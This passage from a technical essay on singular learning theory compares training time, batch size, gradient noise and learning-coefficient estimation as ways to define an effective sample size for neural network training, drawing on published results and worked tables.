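Doubling s halves the training time, apart from the logarithm, and divides the crossover size by about four. The table uses a₀ = 0.001, τ = 1 and Δλ = 100, which is close to the increase in λ from one extra mode in a network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs.

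| Strength s | Training time | Bayesian crossover n | Ratio of n to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 280 | 150 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1,460 | 420 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 7,100 | 1,140 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 248,000 | 10,800 |

If n were proportional to training time, the last column would be constant, but it rises seventyfold over the table. A fixed number of samples per step therefore cannot be right, even in this very simple network. Both kinds of learning pick up the strongest modes first, though, and a more flexible conversion, in which n grows roughly as time to the power 2.7, would fit the table well.

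But even a flexible rule for converting training time to n fails when the modes differ in complexity. Suppose two such networks train side by side, one with 10 inputs and 10 outputs and the other with 1,000 of each, and each has a single mode of strength one. The mode adds about 9.5 to λ in the small network and 999.5 in the large one, so the Bayesian crossover comes at n ≈ 84 and n ≈ 19,800 respectively. The training times are identical, because the equation contains only s, a₀ and τ. The rule would therefore have to convert the same training time to two different values of n.

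The starting weights also make it difficult to treat training time as the sample size. Reducing a₀ a thousandfold doubles the time needed to learn a mode of strength one, from 3.5 to 6.9, but a posterior with a fixed prior doesn't depend on where an optimizer started.

Before the network learns a mode, it sits near a saddle point, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Levine notes that the local learning coefficient is defined only at minima, and leaves what should replace it at a saddle as an open problem. The values of Δλ above therefore come from comparing networks limited to different numbers of modes, where the count of free parameters gives λ. A definition that covers saddle points might change these values, but it could not make the training time depend on complexity, because complexity does not appear in the equation for a.

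### When tokens limit progress and when steps do

The deep linear calculation follows the exact gradient, as if each step averaged over unlimited data. Real steps use a finite batch, and the noise in the gradient determines whether more tokens per step or more steps would help.

Let G be the exact gradient and V the total variance of the gradient from one token. A batch of B independent tokens has a variance of V/B. If the loss has the same curvature h in every direction, a step with learning rate η changes the loss on average by

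−η|G|² + ½hη²(|G|² + V/B)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill, and the second is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases. Choosing the best η gives an average improvement of

(|G|²/2h) × 1/(1 + B_c/B), with B_c = V/|G|²

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) uses the gradient noise scale, B_c, to estimate the critical batch size. If the batch size B is far below B_c, doubling it nearly doubles the progress per step, so progress depends on the number of tokens. If B is far above B_c, a larger batch adds almost nothing, and progress depends on the number of steps. In between, reaching a given loss takes T_min(1 + B_c/B) steps and N_min(1 + B/B_c) tokens, where T_min and N_min are the fewest steps and the fewest tokens that could suffice.

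A run of N tokens therefore makes as much progress as N/(1 + B/B_c) tokens would in very small batches. The table applies this to the reference run, which has 10^7 tokens per step. The last column again assumes that N_eff equals the discounted count and that Δλ is 10^6.

| Critical batch size (tokens) | Equivalent small-batch tokens | Saving needed per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 9 × 10^12 | 0.000003 |
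| 10^7 | 5 × 10^12 | 0.000006 |
| 10^6 | 9 × 10^11 | 0.00003 |
| 10^5 | 10^11 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 10^6 | 13.8 |

The sample size falls to the number of steps only if the critical batch size is one token. One token's gradient would then be as useful as the average over ten million, which is implausible for a language model. The critical batch size also changes during a run. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale rises as the loss falls, because the exact gradient shrinks while the noise remains. A fixed batch can therefore be much larger than the critical size early in training and well below it later.

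Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size more directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They continued training from saved checkpoints with different batch sizes and compared the losses, instead of relying on the noise scale. In the one- and seven-billion-parameter OLMo language models, the critical batch size rose quickly at first and then levelled off. When they trained the smaller model with a batch size that grew during the run, it reached a slightly better loss than the original run with 43% fewer steps. If each step were one observation, the new run should have done worse.

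The critical batch size seems to depend mostly on the amount of data. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size grew with the number of training tokens, but hardly with the size of the model. *Power Lines* reached the same conclusion. Longer runs can therefore use larger batches without wasting many tokens, though a particular commercial run may still exceed its critical size.

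Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) asked in *Beyond Implicit Bias* whether small batches also change what a network learns. Many researchers had thought that gradient noise leads networks to solutions that generalize better. In image and text experiments that used each example only once, Vyas and colleagues found that small batches saved computation but the noise did not improve generalization. They suggest that single-pass training roughly follows the path of noise-free gradient descent, with random deviations around it.

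This makes it less likely that batch size strongly affects which solution a single pass selects. But the experiments compared losses and predictions, and a difference of a few millionths of a nat per token can decide the free-energy comparison. Two runs that get similar results in these tests could still differ in a mechanism that affects very few tokens.

### Two cases with proofs

In regular models, theory gives a clear answer, and it is the number of samples. Polyak and Juditsky (1992), in *Acceleration of Stochastic Approximation by Averaging*, analysed a single pass of gradient descent in which the learning rate falls slowly and the final answer is the average of the weights over all steps. As n grows, the error of this average has the same distribution as the error of the best fit to all n samples. If the model can represent the true distribution, its expected excess loss approaches

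d/(2n)

where d is the number of parameters. According to the theory Levine presents, the excess loss of a Bayesian learner's predictions approaches λ/n, which is also d/(2n) in a regular model. If N_eff is defined by matching the two losses, it equals n. The number of steps does not appear in the result, as long as there are enough of them.

The theorem describes the limit in which samples vastly outnumber parameters. At the reference run's 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives an excess loss of 0.025 nats per token, but it isn't guaranteed to apply at this ratio. Language models gain from a second pass over the same text, which suggests that their training doesn't reach this limit.

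Averaging can also fail in a singular model. If the output depends only on the product of two weights and the best product is 1, then (2, ½) and (½, 2) are both optimal. Their average, (1.25, 1.25), is not optimal because its product is about 1.56. The theorem for regular models relies on a single optimum, around which errors cancel.

The number of steps matters more in high-dimensional linear regression. If the loss has curvature h_i in direction i, T steps of gradient descent at learning rate η multiply the error in that direction by about e^(−ηTh_i). Gradient descent therefore fits the directions in which h_i is greater than 1/(ηT) and barely changes the weights in the rest. *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves bounds with this threshold for averaged weights after a single pass with one sample per step.

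A Bayesian learner with n samples, noise of variance one and a prior of variance one on each weight similarly fits the directions in which h_i is greater than 1/n. So ηT takes the place of n in determining how many directions the learner fits. Training time acts as a sample size here, but the conversion depends on the learning rate and the prior. If the prior variance is v, the matching sample size is ηT/v.

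Suppose the curvatures are h_i = 1/i², the learning rate is 0.1 and the run uses 10^13 samples. The batch size then determines how many directions gradient descent fits.

| Samples per step | Steps | η × steps | Directions fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^13 | 10^12 | 1,000,000 |
| 10^4 | 10^9 | 10^8 | 10,000 |
| 10^7 | 10^6 | 10^5 | 316 |

The Bayesian learner would fit about 3.2 million directions. With the reference run's batch size, gradient descent fits only as many as a Bayesian learner would from 100,000 samples, which is fewer than the number of steps. If the true weight is one in every direction, what gradient descent has not yet learned adds about 0.001 nats per sample to the loss.

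But the training run's estimates in the directions it fits are far more precise than 100,000 samples would allow, because each step averages over ten million. A posterior based on 10^5 samples would fit the right number of directions but be far too uncertain about each, and one based on 10^13 would fit thousands of times too many, so no single N_eff makes the posterior match this training run.

Language models are not linear regressions, and adaptive optimizers weaken the threshold by enlarging the steps in directions where gradients are small. The batch-size experiments also suggest that the number of steps does not severely limit the overall loss in a well-tuned run. The threshold is more likely to matter for rare behaviour. If a mechanism helps on one token in a billion, it contributes about a billion times less to the average curvature than if it helped on every token. In the linear model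 with a typical curvature of one, plain gradient descent would need ηT to be around 10^9 to learn it. At a learning rate of 0.1, that takes 10^10 steps, ten thousand times as many as the reference run has. The earlier shortcut also failed on one token in a billion, and a posterior that counted every token would have rejected it.

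## Gradient noise as an effective sample size

A Bayesian learner with few samples cannot tell nearby parameter settings apart, so its posterior spreads over all of them. Gradient descent on random batches produces a similar spread, because the gradient differs from one batch to the next and keeps the weights moving near a minimum. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch widens the spread. One can convert its width into a sample size by finding how many samples would give an equally wide posterior.

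### One direction near a minimum

Take a single direction in weight space along which the loss is ½hw², where w is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. A step along the exact gradient multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If one token's gradient has variance σ² in this direction, a batch of B independent tokens adds noise of variance σ²/B to the gradient. A variance of S in w before the step therefore becomes

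(1 − ηh)² S + η²σ²/B

after it. The variance stops changing when the pull towards the minimum balances the noise, which happens at

S = ησ² / (Bh(2 − ηh)) ≈ ησ² / (2Bh)

where the approximation holds if ηh is small. A posterior that multiplies the per-token loss by N_eff is a bell curve in w with variance 1/(N_eff h). Setting the two variances equal gives

N_eff ≈ 2B / (ησ²)

The curvature has cancelled, but it returns through σ². As already noted for token scores, σ² equals h when a model reproduces the true distribution of the text. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) derives the equality under the model's own distribution, so it carries over to real data only if the two distributions are close. With σ² = h, the stationary variance is η/(2B) whatever the curvature, and

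N_eff ≈ 2B / (ηh)

This last formula gives a different effective sample size for each direction. It is an original derivation from standard published theorems about the variance, so it has less support than those theorems.

### From one batch to the whole run

Without the approximation, the formula is N_eff = 2B/(ηh) − B. At ηh = 1 this is exactly one batch, because each step jumps to the minimum of the current batch's loss and the weights keep nothing from earlier batches. Between ηh = 1 and ηh = 2, N_eff falls from one batch to zero. Above 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the original distance, and w grows without limit. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that the linearised updates have a stationary variance if η is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. So N_eff is roughly one batch or more,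 except in directions close to instability.

At the other end, a direction takes about 1/(ηh) steps to settle, meaning that its starting distance from the optimum shrinks to 37%. N_eff is therefore about twice the number of tokens the run processes in that time. A direction that settles within T steps has ηh of at least 1/T, so its N_eff is at most 2BT, or twice the tokens in the run. The data don't count double, though, because 37% of the starting distance remains after one settling time. Requiring two settling times would lower the maximum to N.

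The table applies the formula to the reference run. The last column shows how much a solution with extra complexity Δλ = 10^6 would have to lower the loss if the given N_eff applied to the whole comparison.

| ηh | Steps to settle | N_eff | Saving needed per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10^7 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 × 10^8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2 × 10^9 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 2 × 10^11 | 0.0001 |
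| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10^13 | 0.0000015 |

In directions flatter than these, the weights do not settle during the run and stay near their starting values. Noise has had little time to accumulate there, so its small spread is not a sign of precision. Converting that spread into a sample size would give more tokens than the run contains.

N_eff can vary widely within one model. In the linear regression with curvatures 1/i² and a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent fitted 316 directions with the reference run's batch size. The formula gives an N_eff of about 2 × 10^8 for the sharpest of these directions and 2 × 10^13 for the flattest, a ratio of 100,000.

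If a mechanism matters on only a fraction f of the text and has a curvature of one there, its curvature averaged over all text is f, and N_eff is 2B/(ηf). That sample contains 2B/η relevant tokens for every mechanism that has settled, which is 2 × 10^8 at a learning rate of 0.1. A mechanism useful on one token in 10,000 has 10^9 relevant tokens in the reference run, so the noise leaves it as uncertain as if it had been trained on a fifth of them. A posterior that used 2 × 10^8 as its N_eff for the whole run would be too wide for this mechanism, because it would include only 20,000 relevant tokens.

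### Real optimizers and real text

The formula assumes a constant learning rate. Lowering the rate towards the end of a run narrows the movement, but the weights also respond more slowly, and eventually too few steps remain for the variance to keep falling in step with the learning rate. If the rate falls linearly from η to zero over T steps, this happens about

r = √(T/(ηh))

steps before the end. Adding up the noise over the schedule gives a final N_eff of about 2.3Br. For a direction that starts at ηh = 0.1 in the reference run, r is about 3,200 steps and N_eff is 7 × 10^10, almost 400 times its value at a constant rate. For one that starts at ηh = 0.0001, N_eff rises only elevenfold, to about 2 × 10^12. Lowering the learning rate therefore lifts the bottom of the range to around 10^10 and leaves the top where it was.

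Momentum, which carries a fraction 1 − μ of each step over into the next, has the opposite effect. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, show that it changes the stationary variance only by replacing η with η/μ. With the common choice of carrying over 90%, μ is 0.1 and N_eff is ten times smaller.

Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. If noise dominates those gradients, the typical size is √(h/B). *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) derives the stationary variance for this case, and substituting h/B for the variance of the batch gradient gives

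N_eff ≈ (2/η) √(B/h)

At the reference run's batch size and a learning rate of 10^-4, a direction with a curvature of 1 has an N_eff of about 6 × 10^7, and a direction with a curvature of 10^-6 has an N_eff of about 6 × 10^10. The two values differ by a factor of a thousand with Adam, whereas they would differ by a factor of a million under plain gradient descent. Doubling the batch size multiplies N_eff by 1.4, compared with 2 under plain gradient descent. This agrees with the rule that Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) derived and tested in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, which scales Adam's learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The formula is only a rough guide, because Adam rescales individual weights and a direction of curvature usually combines many weights.

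On real text, the gradient variance σ² also differs from the curvature h. If the scores of tokens in one sequence are correlated, σ² is the design effect times h. At a correlation of 0.01, this divides every N_eff in the table by 101. The top of the range is then 2 × 10^11 tokens, close to the effective number of independent tokens in such a run. Even with independent tokens, a model that cannot represent the data may have σ² above or below h in any direction. The more general formula, 2B/(ησ²), still gives the right width in both cases, but it requires measuring σ² rather than inferring it from the curvature.

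### When gradient descent samples a tempered posterior

A tempered posterior multiplies the loss by the same number in every direction. Gradient descent could sample from one only if 2B/(ησ²) were the same in every direction, which requires the noise to be equally strong in all of them. When the noise follows the curvature, gradient descent spreads equally far in sharp and flat directions, but a posterior is wider in the flat ones. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) makes the same objection in general terms. A match requires a particular relation between noise and curvature, which a single learning rate cannot create.

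Mandt and colleagues started this line of work by asking which settings bring gradient descent closest to a posterior. They assumed Gaussian noise with a constant covariance, small steps, and a loss that curves upwards in every direction. Under these assumptions the weights have a Gaussian stationary distribution, and the learning rate that minimises its divergence from the posterior for N samples is 2B/N divided by the average of σ² over all directions. Rearranged, this gives a single best value:

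N = 2B / (η × average σ²)

For the 316 fitted directions of the regression example, the effective sample size is about 4 × 10^10, which is about 200 times too high for the sharpest direction and 500 times too low for the flattest. In an experiment on linear regression with a data set of wine ratings, the measured covariances closely matched the predicted ones.

They also proved that the match becomes exact if the optimizer multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the noise covariance. *Stochastic natural gradient descent draws posterior samples in function space* (Smith, Duckworth and colleagues, 2018) proved a similar result for natural gradient descent, which uses the inverse of a curvature matrix computed from the model's predictions. Every direction then settles at the same rate and has an N_eff of 2B/η. The proof applies near a minimum, for small learning rates, when the model's predictions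 match the true distribution. In the paper's experiments, ensembles of networks had their lowest test loss near the batch size at which this N_eff equals the training set size.

Natural gradient descent would need a learning rate of 2 × 10^-6 to sample the posterior for all 10^13 tokens of the reference run. Each direction would then take 500,000 steps to settle, which is half the run, so a single pass would be barely long enough for the weights to stop depending on their starting values. Mandt and colleagues similarly concluded that samplers of this type can produce at most one effectively independent sample per pass through the data.

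Physicists describe the same balance with a temperature, which corresponds to 1/N_eff when the loss is an average per token. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) hypothesises that training at a fixed learning rate minimises the expected loss minus temperature times entropy, and that the temperature rises with the learning rate. Many papers set the temperature proportional to η/B. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) cites an earlier study that measured a separate temperature for each layer and found a more complicated dependence. This is further evidence that one temperature may not describe a whole network.

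Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test on a language model in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*. They trained a model with 6.6 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then started 50 independent runs of plain gradient descent from the same point at each of three learning rates. The runs' spread along the 20 sharpest directions levelled off at a value proportional to the learning rate and roughly independent of the curvature, as the formula S = η/(2B) predicts.

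This supports the claim that N_eff is proportional to 1/(ηh), but not the factor of 2B, because Ignashin and colleagues fitted the ratio of noise to curvature at the lowest learning rate instead of deriving it from the batch size. The result also covers only twenty of 6.6 million directions, so it is weak evidence about the flat ones. In a smaller model, where they could compute the curvature exactly, the runs were still spreading along nearly flat directions when the experiment ended.

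Their theory accounts for variation in the curvature from batch to batch, which the one-direction calculation leaves out. If the variance of the curvature is Γ, the stationary variance exists only when ηΓ is less than h(2 − ηh). A nearly flat direction can fail this condition, so the variance along it may keep growing no matter how long the run is.

The distribution of weights that SGD reaches can differ from a Bayesian posterior in more than scale. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) exactly solves a model in which the weights end up on a line, while the posterior gives positive probability density to every setting of the weights. The divergence between the two is infinite for every choice of N_eff.

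### Degenerate minima

Mandt and colleagues assumed a bowl-shaped minimum, which singular models do not have. *Almost Bayesian* drops this assumption and models late training as diffusion. The model combines λ with the spectral dimension, which describes how quickly the weights spread through the low-loss volume around a solution.

If the process reaches a steady state, the probability of a setting w is proportional to exp(−L(w)/D), in units where a friction constant equals one. This is the form of a tempered posterior, with 1/D as N_eff. The diffusion coefficient D is

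D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

where d_s is the spectral dimension and ξ is the length scale at which one measures the movement. Since D depends on the local λ, the multiplier can differ from one solution to another. The paper interprets this as a correction for accessibility, because gradient descent concentrates in regions that it can easily reach, and the posterior ignores how hard a region is to reach.

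Its experiments covered fully connected networks on handwritten digits, three small language models (TinyStories-1M, TinyLlama-15M and TinyStories-33M), and the image models ResNet18, ResNet34 and VGG16. The language model experiments continued training from finished checkpoints and measured how far the weights moved. The distance grew as a power of the number of steps, with exponents of 0.33, 0.32 and 0.49 respectively, compared with 0.5 for ordinary random movement. The fits were good, but they show only that the distance follows a power law. The spectral dimensions come from the same fits, so they are not an independent check.

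*Almost Bayesian* made the comparison with a posterior on a much simpler task. It trained many small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared how often gradient descent and a Bayesian sampler ended in each. The frequencies differed, but correcting for accessibility with ξ = 0.5 made them nearly identical. However, ξ was chosen by checking which values made the theory match the distribution from gradient descent. The result therefore shows that a correction of this form can work on a toy problem, but it doesn't show that the theory can predict N_eff for a new run. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version also limits the claim to "vanilla SGD" (plain stochastic gradient descent) and to a steady state "if it exists".

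Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies how noise moves the weights among settings that all have the minimum loss. His process follows the exact gradient of the loss on a fixed data set and adds random noise of equal strength in every direction. As the learning rate shrinks, the weights stay closer to the set of minima but keep moving along it.

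For the loss a²b², whose minima form a cross, weights that start on one arm drift towards the centre and stop there. The pull towards the centre is inversely proportional to their distance from it. The centre has the same λ as the arms but a higher multiplicity, so it is more degenerate. For a⁴b², λ is 1/2 on the line b = 0 and 1/4 on the line a = 0. Weights that start on b = 0 move along it until they reach a = 0, and then stay on that line.

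Larsson finds the same tendency for a very general class of losses, which is encouraging for the equal-loss rule. His result could also mean that the preference does not depend on any sample size, since the data set is fixed throughout. But he derives only a candidate for the limiting process and does not prove that the weights converge to it. His method does not cover noise proportional to the curvature, and it requires an analytic loss, which excludes networks with ReLU units.

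The movement would also be slow, since covering a distance of one along a valley takes roughly B/(η²σ²) steps. In the reference run, with a learning rate of 0.1 and σ² = 1, that is 10^9 steps, a thousand times as many as the run has.

### Noise that hides a slope

Singular learning theory describes the neighbourhood of a minimum, and large models probably never get close to one. The noise floor suggests a way around this. At a fixed learning rate and batch size, gradient noise keeps the average loss above a certain level, however much data the run uses. The optimizer cannot consistently lower the loss below that level, so a gently sloping region behaves like a flat one. The region's volume should then determine how much time the weights spend there, as it does in the theory for solutions of equal loss. If this is right, the preference for large volumes would begin as soon as training reached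 the noise floor, and would not require a minimum or exact degeneracy. Stopping a run early might have a similar effect, because training has not yet separated many of the possible weight settings.

How well this works depends on the noise in flat directions. When noise is proportional to curvature, it weakens along with the slope in flatter directions, so gradient descent has the same spread, √(η/(2B)), in every direction that has settled. At a learning rate η of 0.1 and the reference run's batch size B, the spread is 0.00007. Whatever its curvature, a direction looks flat on that scale only if the weights can move no further than that in it.

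The argument works better if the noise is equally strong in every direction. With σ² = 1 everywhere, the spread reaches a distance of one when the curvature falls to η/(2B), or 5 × 10^-9. But directions with a curvature below 1/(ηT), or 10^-5, do not settle within the run's million steps. As curvature falls in the reference run, lack of time therefore starts to hide a slope at a curvature 2,000 times larger than the one at which noise does. For large batches and a single pass, the argument from early stopping is stronger.

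The noise-floor argument also applies only if the run reaches a steady state. Mandt and colleagues divide training into a search phase, a phase in which the weights head fairly directly for a nearby minimum, and a final phase in which noise dominates and the weights sample their stationary distribution. They say their assumptions often fail during the search phase. In a single pass over a large corpus, the loss usually keeps falling until the learning rate drops, and a change of data mixture moves the minimum. Sharp directions settle in a few hundred steps and can follow a slowly moving minimum, so the formula for N_eff may hold for them throughout. It is much less likely to hold for the flat directions, which account for most of the difference between the candidate sample sizes.

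Even a steady state around one solution may not determine which solution training finds. Mandt and colleagues note that the time to escape a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier. The exponent is roughly the barrier's height in nats per token times N_eff. At an N_eff of 2 × 10^8, a barrier of one millionth of a nat per token gives an exponent of about 200, so the weights would essentially never cross it.

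In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) study small networks that learn modular addition. They use λ to rank the memorising and generalising solutions, but treat the timing of the transition between them as dependent on the optimizer. They accept that gradient descent with a constant learning rate can often approximate a tempered posterior, but explicitly decline to equate the sample size with training time.

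## The sample size used when complexity is measured

The crossover condition needs Δλ as well as N_eff. For a deep network, λ is estimated by sampling, which requires first choosing a value of nβ. This value is also a sample size, and in recent work on language models it is 10 or 30, whereas the reference run has 10^13 tokens.

### How the estimator works

Lau and colleagues introduced the standard estimator. It starts from the trained weights w* and lets a sampler wander around them, visiting each setting w with a probability proportional to

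exp(−nβ L_n(w) − ½κ|w − w*|²)

The second term in the exponent, whose strength is κ, keeps the sampler near w*. The estimate is

measured λ = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at w*)

The sampler is usually stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes gradient steps on small batches and adds random noise at each step so that the weights keep moving.

We can see why this works from a quadratic loss, which is ½hw² along a direction with curvature h. If we ignore κ, the sampled weights have variance 1/(nβh) in that direction, so their average loss is 1/(2nβ) above the minimum. Multiplying by nβ gives ½, so the estimate for d such directions is d/2. This is the correct λ for a regular model, and it doesn't depend on nβ.

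The theoretical choice of β comes from the free energy. Write q for the number that multiplies the average loss, and λ(q) for the measured λ when nβ = q. If the localising term serves as the prior, the free energy grows with q at a rate equal to the average sampled loss, which is L_n(w*) + λ(q)/q. Adding up these contributions from q = 0 to q = n gives

F_n = n L_n(w*) + ∫₀ⁿ λ(q)/q dq

If λ(q) is a constant λ for all q above one, the integral is about λ log n, which recovers the free-energy formula. The total loss of the sampled weights is n L_n(w*) + nλ/q, which equals the free energy when q = n/log n, or β = 1/log n. Watanabe derived this temperature for his information criterion, which estimates the free energy from a single round of sampling.

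### Why practice abandoned β = 1/log n

Lau and colleagues used β = 1/log n. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, explain that later work used other values because the sampler behaves better with them. They justify the change with a theorem of Watanabe's, under which the estimate remains valid when β = β₀/log n for some constant β₀ other than one.

The sampler needs many more tokens when n is large. If n is the reference run's token count, nβ = n/log n is 3.3 × 10^11. Each step of the sampler multiplies the gradient by nβ, which also multiplies the random error from using a small batch. To sample the right distribution, the batch error has to stay well below the noise that the sampler adds on purpose, so the steps must be tiny. Suppose the variance of one token's gradient equals the curvature, and the batch error may contribute a tenth as much variance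 as the added noise. The sampler then needs about 5nβ tokens before its samples stop depending on its starting point, whatever the batch size. That is 1.7 × 10^12 tokens, a sixth of the whole training run, and directions flatter than the sharpest one take proportionally longer. At nβ = 30, it is 150 tokens.

One alternative replaces n with the sampler's batch size m, so that nβ = m/log m. A batch of 100 contexts gives about 22. The other is to pick a value of nβ that works. The documentation of *DevInterp* (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026), a software library created by the research organisation Timaeus, sets nβ to 30 in all its examples. Its introductory script runs on a language model with half a billion parameters. The documentation warns that all sampling is sensitive to such settings. Chen and Murfet report nβ = 10 for experiments on Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters.

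| Setting | nβ | Sample size n for which n/log n = nβ | 1/nβ (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, Chen and Murfet | 10 | 36 | 0.1 |
| *DevInterp* examples | 30 | 150 | 0.03 |
| Reference run, n = sequences | 4.8 × 10^7 | 10^9 | 2 × 10^-8 |
| Reference run, n = tokens | 3.3 × 10^11 | 10^13 | 3 × 10^-12 |

A measurement at nβ = 30 uses the temperature that the theory gives for a data set of 150 tokens. Watanabe's theorem doesn't help much here, because it assumes that β₀ stays fixed as n grows. With n = 10^13 and nβ = 30, β₀ would have to be about 10^-10.

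Summing the loss over tokens instead of averaging it would not bring nβ close to 10^13. Hoogland and colleagues average the loss over the tokens of a context, so their nβ multiplies a per-token loss. Chen and Murfet write the training loss of a context as a sum over its tokens. If their nβ of 10 multiplies such a sum, then for the reference run's sequences of 10^4 tokens it would correspond to 10^5 for the per-token loss, which is still a hundred million times smaller than 10^13.

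### What a small nβ measures

Loss differences well below 1/nβ hardly affect where the sampler goes, just as differences below 1/N_eff hardly affect a posterior, so 1/nβ sets the resolution of the measurement. At nβ = 30 the resolution is 0.03 nats per token, which is ten thousand times larger than the reduction in loss that would justify a million units of complexity if every token counted toward the sample size.

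The choice of nβ limits how large a λ the estimator can return. The measured λ is nβ times the rise in loss, and the loss should not rise above that of a uniform guess. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a uniform guess has a loss of 10.8 nats. At nβ = 10, with the usual per-token average loss, the measured λ of Pythia-6.9B cannot exceed about 108 unless the sampled weights predict worse than chance. The model's theoretical maximum λ is about 3.5 billion. A small measured λ for a large model is therefore not evidence that its λ is small at the resolution of a training run.

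The localising term lowers the estimate further. With it, a direction of curvature h contributes

½ × nβh / (nβh + κ)

instead of ½. Chen and Murfet set κ to 300 for Pythia-6.9B. With nβ = 10, a direction needs a curvature of 30 to contribute even a quarter, and a direction with a curvature of one contributes 0.016. Raising nβ to 10^4 with the same κ would bring the latter up to 0.49. The measured λ therefore depends on nβ in two ways, through the shape of the loss and through the ratio of nβ to κ.

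Rare behaviour has almost no effect on the measured complexity. If a mechanism saves 5 nats on a fraction f of tokens, removing it raises the average loss by 5f, which exceeds the resolution at nβ = 30 only if f is above 1/150. For the shortcut discussed earlier, which failed on one token in a billion, the difference in the exponent is 1.5 × 10^-7, so the sampler would not distinguish the shortcut from the intended behaviour. Many rare mechanisms can still have a measurable effect together, especially if they share weights.

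### Modes of the data

Chen and Murfet use patterns in the data to describe what a coarse measurement leaves out. They put the probability of each continuation of each context in a matrix, then use singular value decomposition to write the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, called modes, ordered by strength. Each mode links a group of contexts to a group of continuations. In the Pile, a large text corpus, one strong mode links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the next token "to". Another links text inside an open bracket to the closing bracket. In the simplest case, two tokens that occur only together form their own mode, whose strength is the square root of the pair's probability.

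Dropping all modes weaker than some cutoff gives a simplified distribution of text. The main theorem compares two samplers that start from the same weights and use the same random noise, one with the real distribution and the other with the simplified one. If A bounds the difference between the gradients of the two losses and B bounds the difference between the losses, then with high probability the two measured λs differ by no more than a bound that depends on A, B, nβ, κ and the smoothness of the loss. With the Pythia settings, a curvature of at most 20 and a gradient of at most 10, this bound is 10A + 20B.

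The coefficient of B is 2nβ, so if the two losses differ by 0.01 nats, that term allows a discrepancy in measured λ of 0.2 at nβ = 10 and of 6.7 billion at nβ = 3.3 × 10^11. Chen and Murfet conclude that β controls the resolution, and that raising it makes the estimate include rarer pairs of tokens.

The theorem's conditions may not hold in practice. With the Pythia settings, the largest curvature must be below 30, but a small image network was measured at 150. Chen and Murfet found no such measurements for large transformers. They suggest halving nβ and doubling κ, which would raise the limit to 120. The curvature limit also means that the localising term is stronger than the loss in every direction, so for a bowl-shaped loss each direction contributes less than half its full amount to the estimate. The theorem bounds how much the weak modes can change the estimate, but it doesn't show that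 a real network is insensitive to them. Chen and Murfet support that claim with plausibility arguments, such as a network's limited capacity to memorise pairs and its tendency to learn coarse distinctions before fine ones.

It has long been a puzzle that the estimator gives stable values even though a trained language model is probably not at a minimum of the loss, the only place where λ is defined. Chen and Murfet suggest that the weights may be close to a minimum of the simplified loss, which includes only the modes the network has learned, but they say this does not completely resolve the puzzle.

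They also note that researchers who estimate λ for transformers have hardly studied the effect of β, beyond choosing a setting that works. The available evidence on how measured complexity changes with sample size comes from much smaller networks.

### Sample size as inverse temperature

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, approached the question without a sampler near a trained network. They started from the fact that the number of samples N multiplies the average loss in the posterior just as inverse temperature multiplies energy in physics. The authors call this "just a pattern matching exercise", but it suggests what to measure. In physics, heat capacity is the rate at which a system's energy rises with temperature. The corresponding quantity for a learner is

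C(N) = −N² dU/dN

where U(N) is the average loss on the next sample after N samples, or in practice the test loss. If the free-energy formula holds exactly, U is L(w₀) + λ/N and C equals λ at every N. If C changes with N, no single λ describes the network at those sample sizes.

To estimate the capacity, they trained 100 networks at each of about 15 subset sizes and differentiated a curve fitted to the test losses. The capacity was nearly constant for very small and very large N and rose sharply in between.

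| Network and data | Weights | Fitted capacity | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.8% |
| Convolutional (LeNet), handwritten digits | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.5% |
| Convolutional (ALLCNN), photographs | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 1.7% |
| Wide-ResNet, photographs | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 1.9% |
| Recurrent, Wikipedia text | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 0.04% |

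The rise is evidence that effective complexity depends on sample size. The evidence for a plateau at large N is weaker because the fitted curve was S-shaped and had to level off, although polynomial fits gave similar estimates. Two of the uncertainties are almost as large as the estimates. The networks were trained in the ordinary way, not sampled from a posterior, so the capacity describes how their test loss improved with data.

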